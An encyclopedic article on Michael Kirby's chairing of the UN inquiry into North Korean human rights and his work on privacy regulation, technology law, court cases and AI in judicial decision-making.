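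The commission invited North Korean officials to make representations at the hearings, but they did not reply. It later sent them its detailed findings for correction. In January 2014 Kirby wrote to the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, and offered to go to Pyongyang to discuss the findings. In the letter he also drew Kim's attention to the rule that a superior may be criminally responsible for crimes his subordinates commit.

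The commissioners' standard of proof was "reasonable grounds". They accepted that something had happened when they had a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe it. This standard is well below the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. They stressed that they were neither a court nor a prosecutor, and could decide only whether the evidence justified a criminal investigation, not whether any individual was guilty.

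The commissioners found that North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity, and were still committing them, under policies set "at the highest level of the State". The crimes included extermination, enslavement, torture, rape, forced abortion and knowingly causing prolonged starvation. The commissioners estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, and that hundreds of thousands had died in such camps over five decades. They also found that state decisions had caused at least hundreds of thousands of deaths from hunger, chiefly in the famine of the 1990s. They reported that well over 200,000 people brought from other countries might be victims of enforced disappearance. Most of these people were taken during the Korean War or came from Japan's Korean minority after 1959.

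When he presented the report on 17 February 2014, Kirby said there were "many parallels" with the crimes of the Nazis. The commissioners had made a similar comparison about the camps, but they made no finding of genocide. In law, genocide means an attempt to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and North Korea mostly persecuted people for their supposed political views.

The commissioners' main recommendation was that the UN Security Council refer North Korea to the International Criminal Court (ICC). North Korea had not joined the court, so without a referral the ICC's prosecutor could not act on crimes committed there by North Koreans. The alternative was a special UN tribunal, which could have dealt with the famine; the ICC could not, because it cannot try crimes committed before July 2002. The commissioners also called for sanctions on the individuals most responsible,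 but not on the economy as a whole, and urged China to stop sending escapees back.

### Challenges to the evidence

North Korea dismissed the evidence as fabricated, and in April 2014 its state news agency attacked Kirby for being gay. A more serious problem arose in January 2015, when Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known witness, admitted that part of his testimony was false. He had said he spent his whole childhood in Camp 14, a political prison camp, but now said he was moved to the nearby Camp 18 when he was six. North Korea argued that this discredited the whole report.

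Kirby and his colleagues replied that Shin was one of more than 300 witnesses and that their conclusions did not depend on him. That is a sound defence of the finding that the camps exist and are brutal, which former guards, other inmates, neighbours and satellite images also supported. It is a weaker defence of individual stories. The commissioners had heard Shin in person and had not discovered the error, and without access to the camps they had few ways to check such details. North Korea could have challenged the witnesses but chose not to take part. All the witnesses had left the country, many of them years earlier, and people who flee may have suffered more than those who stay. A criminal court would have to test each account again.

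### What followed

For a few months North Korea became more cooperative. It allowed reunions of families divided by the Korean War, invited the UN's human rights chief to visit and discussed technical help. In December 2014 the General Assembly encouraged the Security Council to consider a referral to the ICC, and on 22 December the Security Council voted by 11 to 2 to put North Korea's human rights on its agenda. China and Russia voted against, but no member can veto a procedural decision. They could have vetoed a referral, and the Council has never voted on one.

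North Korea made its concessions under the threat of a referral, so the pressure may have produced them. It reversed several of them after the December vote, as OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025) recounts, but this does not necessarily mean that the pressure was counterproductive.

The office interviewed 314 victims and witnesses for its review of the period from January 2014 to May 2025. It concluded that conditions had not improved overall and had in many instances worsened. At least six new laws had widened the use of the death penalty, which now covers acts such as distributing foreign films and music. Surveillance had increased, the state had restricted the private markets that many families depended on for food, and at least four political prison camps were still operating. Border controls were much tighter, with orders during the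 pandemic to shoot people on sight. Fewer people now escape, so there are fewer new witnesses to interview.

OHCHR found some improvements. Former detainees reported slightly less violence by guards, and people with disabilities could now live in Pyongyang. North Korea ratified the disability rights convention in 2016, as the inquiry had recommended. But it had not carried out most of the 19 recommendations the inquiry made to it, and nobody had faced trial for international crimes. The UN did adopt the proposal for a field office to collect evidence, and the office opened in Seoul in 2015. It stores testimony that prosecutors could use if a court ever gets jurisdiction, and this may prove the inquiry's most useful practical result.

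Elizabeth Salmón, the current Special Rapporteur, repeated the High Commissioner's assessment to the Human Rights Council in March 2026. She also proposed measurable indicators to track whether North Korea acts on other countries' recommendations, according to Human Rights Watch's *North Korea's Rights Crisis, Not Just Missiles, Needs Global Attention* (2026). On 30 March the Council adopted by consensus the resolution *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026), which again urged North Korea to carry out the inquiry's recommendations.

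A General Assembly committee had passed its yearly resolution on North Korea without a vote since 2016, but in November the United States demanded one and then abstained. The resolution passed by 95 votes to 14, with 58 abstentions, as reported in IANS's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026). The American delegate, Dan Negrea, said that his government's view of conditions in North Korea had not changed. The United States objected to the resolution's reference to the ICC, where Kirby's commission had wanted the case sent.

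## Technology regulation from the 1980 privacy guidelines to generative AI

The Law Reform Commission's privacy inquiry led to Kirby's first major international post. In 1978 the OECD, which then had 24 member countries, set up an expert group on privacy and the flow of personal data across borders. The Australian government sent Kirby to Paris, and the group elected him chair. He thought he was chosen partly because Australia was weak, so neither the Americans nor the Europeans had much to fear from it.

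Computers had enabled organisations to retrieve a person's details years after collecting them and assemble a profile that might be misleading, as Kirby explained in a 2003 essay. They could then use the profile to make decisions about someone who did not know a file existed. European bodies had begun to draft rules on this, and the OECD wanted rules that would also work across the Atlantic.

The American delegates wanted data to move freely, with little regulation. They relied on the First Amendment, which bars Congress from restricting free speech. The Europeans wanted strict controls, because officials under Nazi occupation had used paper files to find their victims. Kirby (2006) observed in *Technology & Law* that each side's principles also suited its economic interests.

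Kirby often told a story from a Paris conference of those years. A man in the audience asked the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, why most French Jews had survived the war and most Dutch Jews had not. The man then answered that the Dutch identity card was very hard to forge and the French one was easy. The German occupiers introduced the Dutch card in 1941, not the Dutch government in the 1930s as the man said, and historians give several other reasons for the difference in survival. Kirby took from the story that a free society sometimes needs some inefficiency. In 2006 he used a similar argument in the High Court to defend Australia's federal system.

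### The eight principles

The OECD's council adopted the group's Guidelines on 23 September 1980. They contain eight principles for anyone who holds personal data.

| Principle | What the holder of the data should do |
|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect data lawfully and fairly, where appropriate with the person's knowledge or consent |
| Data quality | Keep data relevant, accurate and up to date |
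| Purpose specification | State the purpose by the time of collection |
| Use limitation | Use or disclose data for another purpose only with consent or legal authority |
| Security safeguards | Protect data against loss and unauthorised access |
| Openness | Be open about what data it holds and why |
| Individual participation | Let people see their data and challenge errors |
| Accountability | Answer for compliance with the other principles |

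The Europeans got a common minimum standard of protection. In return, member countries were to avoid blocking data flows to any other member that substantially observed the Guidelines, and they could rely partly on industry self-regulation, which suited the Americans. The Guidelines are a non-binding recommendation, but Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand drew on them in their own laws.

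Kirby chaired a second OECD group, on data security, in 1991 and 1992. The security guidelines that followed in 1992 included a principle that governments and companies should periodically reassess their measures as information systems change. The eight principles of the 1980 privacy guidelines included no equivalent. Kirby later regarded this kind of change as the main difficulty in regulating technology.

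### The Privacy Act

The Law Reform Commission published two narrower reports in 1979, on privacy in defamation law and in the census. Its main report followed in 1983 and drew on the OECD principles as its basis. Australia formally accepted the Guidelines in 1984, and parliament passed the Privacy Act in 1988, after the government failed to introduce a national identity card.

The Act at first applied mainly to federal agencies, which had to follow eleven Information Privacy Principles. In 2000 parliament extended it to many private businesses, under ten National Privacy Principles that took effect in December 2001. Thirteen Australian Privacy Principles replaced both sets in 2014. In his speeches of 2007 and 2008, Kirby quoted the National Privacy Principles as if they had been in the Act from the start. Their later date matters because he was arguing that technology had overtaken these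 principles.

### Search engines and use limitation

Kirby's example was use limitation. A person might give a club their details for a printed members' list. If the list later appears online, an employer, a creditor or a former spouse can use a search engine to find those details within seconds, for purposes that neither the person nor the club had in mind. Kirby (2007) wrote in *Computers & Law* that the principle "went out of the window" because search engines were too useful to forbid. *Four Parables and a Reflection on Regulating the Net* (2008), his talk to the internet industry, compared a lawmaker who tried to stop search engines to King Canute ordering back the tide.

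He was right that search engines made the principle much harder to apply, but he went too far in calling it obsolete, as he had in 2006. The Australian parliament imposed use limitation on private businesses in 2000, when Google was already two years old, and kept it in the 2014 principles. When the OECD revised its Guidelines in 2013, it left all eight principles unchanged and added provisions on privacy management programmes, data breach notification and national privacy strategies.

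Courts and regulators have also acted without banning a useful service. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice held that a person could require Google to remove some results from searches on his name. Australia's privacy regulator sued Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for disclosing users' data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled in December 2024, agreeing to a A$50 million payment programme without admitting liability.

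Kirby had softened his position by March 2010, when he returned to Paris to address the OECD committee considering the Guidelines' future. Kirby (2010), in *The History, Achievement and Future of the 1980 OECD Guidelines on Privacy*, treated use limitation as a question of whether the privacy gained by restricting a flow of data was worth the cost. He accepted that some loss of control over personal data was inevitable, but told the committee not to give up on privacy. He also worried that young people on social networks might disclose things that would harm them decades later.

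Generative AI has revived the problem because developers train models on text that people posted for other reasons. The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* compares the Guidelines with the organisation's separate AI principles and discusses how specialists in the two fields could work together.

### When to make a law

Kirby saw a general problem in both the search engines and the human tissue inquiry. Technology may change during the years a legislature takes to consult and draft a law. Western Australia, for instance, required police to record confessions on "videotape", and parliament had to amend the law when digital recording arrived.

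He developed the argument most fully in a speech in Canberra in May 2008, summing up a London conference on law and technology held at Easter 2007. He organised much of the speech around five paradoxes. Hardly anyone was an expert in regulating technology, so the few who took it up might have disproportionate influence. Doing nothing was itself a decision, yet a premature law could be worse than none. The United States promoted both free speech and the copyright laws that restrict it. Technology spread information widely but also gave corporations power that voters could not review. Lawyers neglected the subject, although Kirby thought it more important than almost any other in the law. By contrast, he had recently addressed more than 600 lawyers and accountants at a conference on tax.

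The paradox about doing nothing is the most useful for a legislator. If no law forbids reproductive cloning, only conscience, an ethics committee or a lack of money will stop a scientist from attempting it. But a strict law may send the research abroad. Australia's experience illustrates both risks. In 2002 parliament banned human cloning, including cloning to produce embryonic cells for research, and provided for an independent review. In December 2005 the reviewers recommended allowing scientists to create embryos for therapeutic research under licence. The government first rejected the idea, then allowed a free vote. The change passed the House of Representatives by 82 votes to 62 and the Senate by 34 to 31, although the Prime Minister and the Leader of the Opposition voted against it. One argument for the change was that other countries would do the research anyway and Australians would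 then use the results.

Kirby drew seven lessons from the conference, several of which restated the paradoxes. Another was that regulators should treat different technologies differently, since nuclear weapons need control more urgently than software does. Regulators should also base rules on good science, a lesson Kirby had learned from June Osborn, an American professor of public health, on the Global Commission on AIDS. They should also expect cultures to disagree and accept that a national law has limited power over a global technology. For example, a French court had ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, but such an order was hard to enforce against an American company.

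He proposed more public inquiries like the Law Reform Commission's, more use of regulations made by ministers under an Act, and laws in general terms that would not go out of date so quickly. The inquiries are the best of these, and the cloning review is a good example. The other two have drawbacks that he did not really address. Ministers can change regulations quickly because parliament examines them less closely, so using them more could add to the lack of democratic control that worried him. Use limitation was already a rule in general terms, and if search engines really had made it ineffective, its general wording had done little to keep it from going out of date.

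### Rules built into machines

By 2007 Kirby was also concerned about rules that no legislature had made. He took this idea from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who uses "code" to mean technical design that controls what people can do, as a law would. A court applying a statute normally has to give reasons, and the loser can often appeal. But a company that writes a restriction into its software mainly protects its own interests, and users may not know the restriction exists.

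An internet filter at the High Court blocked the Archbishop of Canterbury's website when Kirby wanted to read a speech there, presumably because the speech dealt with homosexuality. The Vatican's website was still accessible. Kirby had the filter overridden, which was easier for a High Court justice to arrange than it would be for most people. Another speaker at the London conference described how the Saudi government had unblocked a gay website after an appeal, while some filters in Britain offered no appeal.

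His favourite example was a ticket barrier. Some years before the conference, he had flown from Australia to Paris for a UNESCO meeting, bought a train ticket at the airport and, very tired, left it in a machine on the way. When he had to change to the Metro at the Gare du Nord, he had no ticket, no cash and nobody to ask. A single bar blocked his way, so he jumped over it. By 2007 the Paris operator had replaced the bars in some stations with full-height metal gates. Passengers could still jump London's automatic barriers, which sometimes had staff beside them who could let people through.

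Passengers in both cities already had to pay, but the new gates changed how the operator enforced that rule. A passenger could get past a low bar without paying and explain himself afterwards, and an inspector could decide whether to accept the explanation. The full-height gate removed that discretion. Kirby thought any legal system needed room for mistakes and unusual cases, and that engineers might remove that room without anyone having voted for it.

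One objection to Kirby's argument is that the Paris operator installed the gates because so many people were travelling without paying, and most of them had not lost a ticket. A bar low enough for an honest passenger to jump would not stop them. His argument supports a help button or a member of staff better than it supports a low bar, because either would allow exceptions without leaving passengers to decide for themselves whether they deserved one.

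### Sony and Gutnick

The High Court considered restrictions enforced by code in *Stevens v Sony* (2005). Sony's PlayStation checked each game disc for an access code that ordinary copying did not reproduce. The check blocked copied discs, but also genuine discs bought in another of the three regions into which Sony had divided the world. Eddy Stevens sold and fitted chips that bypassed it. The Copyright Act prohibited the sale of devices for evading a "technological protection measure", which it defined as something designed to prevent or inhibit the infringement of copyright.

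The court unanimously decided for Stevens. Sony's check made a copied disc unusable but did not prevent the copying, which was the infringement. The justices also rejected Sony's argument that playing a game created another unlawful copy in the console's memory. Kirby agreed in separate reasons, citing Lessig and noting the tension between expanding copyright and free expression. He later said that people may use their own property as they like unless parliament has clearly taken that right away.

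Parliament changed the definition in 2006. Kirby attributed this to American pressure after the judgment, under the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States. The pressure was real, but Australia had signed the agreement in 2004 and would have had to strengthen its law whoever won the case. The new Act also allowed people to get round regional restrictions on films and games they had bought lawfully abroad. The episode supports Kirby's view that small countries have limited freedom to set their own rules, but it shows that a legislature can still decide which parts of a company's code the law will protect.

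*Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002) raised the related problem of applying one country's law to a global network. Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued the American publisher Dow Jones in Victoria over an article that subscribers to its magazine *Barron's* could read online. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where it kept its servers, and that American law should apply. The High Court held unanimously that defamation occurs where people download and read the material, because that is where it damages a reputation. Gutnick could therefore sue in Victoria for the harm he suffered there.

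Kirby agreed with the result but was less comfortable with it than his colleagues were. He considered whether the internet was different enough to need a new common law rule. The rule Dow Jones proposed would in practice have applied American law to much of the world's online speech, because so many servers were in the United States. The existing rule, however, exposed publishers to the law of every country where they had readers. He concluded that the answer would have to come from legislation and international agreement. In *Osmond* he had created a general duty for officials without waiting for parliament, but here he thought the change was too large for a court.

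### Automated decisions and human judgement

Kirby's views on whether machines could judge varied more than later summaries suggest. In his 2003 essay he found it "difficult to conceive of a machine that has the will to do justice". He noted that officials were already automating some tax and migration rules, and wanted courts to keep their flexibility and discretion as automation spread.

Four years later he was less sure that the difficulty was permanent. In October 2007 he told the New South Wales Society for Computers and the Law that nobody had yet programmed a computer with a desire for individual justice, but that it was "far from impossible" that someone would. In the 2008 Canberra speech he said the will to do justice was unique to human beings "so far at least", and asked whether future AI might acquire it.

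He also saw practical benefits in automation. In *Interview with Justice Kirby, High Court judge and human rights advocate*, published by the legal software company Josef, he recalled that as a young lawyer he often had to tell people not to sue because the costs would exceed anything they could win. A German judge once told him that Australia had the Rolls-Royce of legal systems and Germany the Volkswagen, then asked how many people could afford a Rolls-Royce. Kirby said that Britain's online courts gave him hope of affordable justice. He also mentioned airports, where machines now make decisions that immigration officers used to make. Australia's automated passport gates send travellers they cannot clear to an officer, an exception that the Paris barrier did not provide.

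Kirby wrote the *Foreword* (2025) to *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*. In *Book Review*, Bell (2025), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, reports that Kirby identified the book's theme as the balance between innovation and concerns such as bias, privacy and accountability. Bell notes that judges in several countries have already used generative AI in their work, and argues that any judge who does so must understand its limitations. One limitation is that even a model's designers often cannot explain how it reached its answer.

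Kirby gave a keynote on AI and the law in Brisbane on 12 March 2026. The organisers' notice, the University of Queensland's *AI, Law and Access to Justice* (2026), says he has "consistently argued" that technology can assist the law but "can never replace" the human judgement that justice requires. This does not fit what he said in 2007. He may have changed his mind, but the wording is the organisers'. Another notice for the same event, the University of Queensland Law School's *AI, Law and Access to Justice*, said only that he would discuss "where human judgement must remain", which implies that it need not remain everywhere. He returned to the subject on 5 May in an address covering judicial empathy and the rise of AI, according to the University of New England's *Public Lectures*.

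The two positions are compatible if the 2007 remark was about what machines might be able to do and the notice is about what society should let them decide. His own arguments partly support this reading. A machine that could recognise an unusual case would resolve much of his complaint about the Metro barrier, but his complaint about code would remain, because a company would still have chosen how the machine weighed one person's hardship against another's, and the person affected might have no way to challenge that choice. On this reading, a human judge would be needed less because of any permanent limit of computers than because the public must be able to hold the decision-maker to account.

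From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must also describe the kinds of decisions. The new rules do not entitle a person to reasons for a particular decision, which Osmond had wanted, or to have a human reconsider it.
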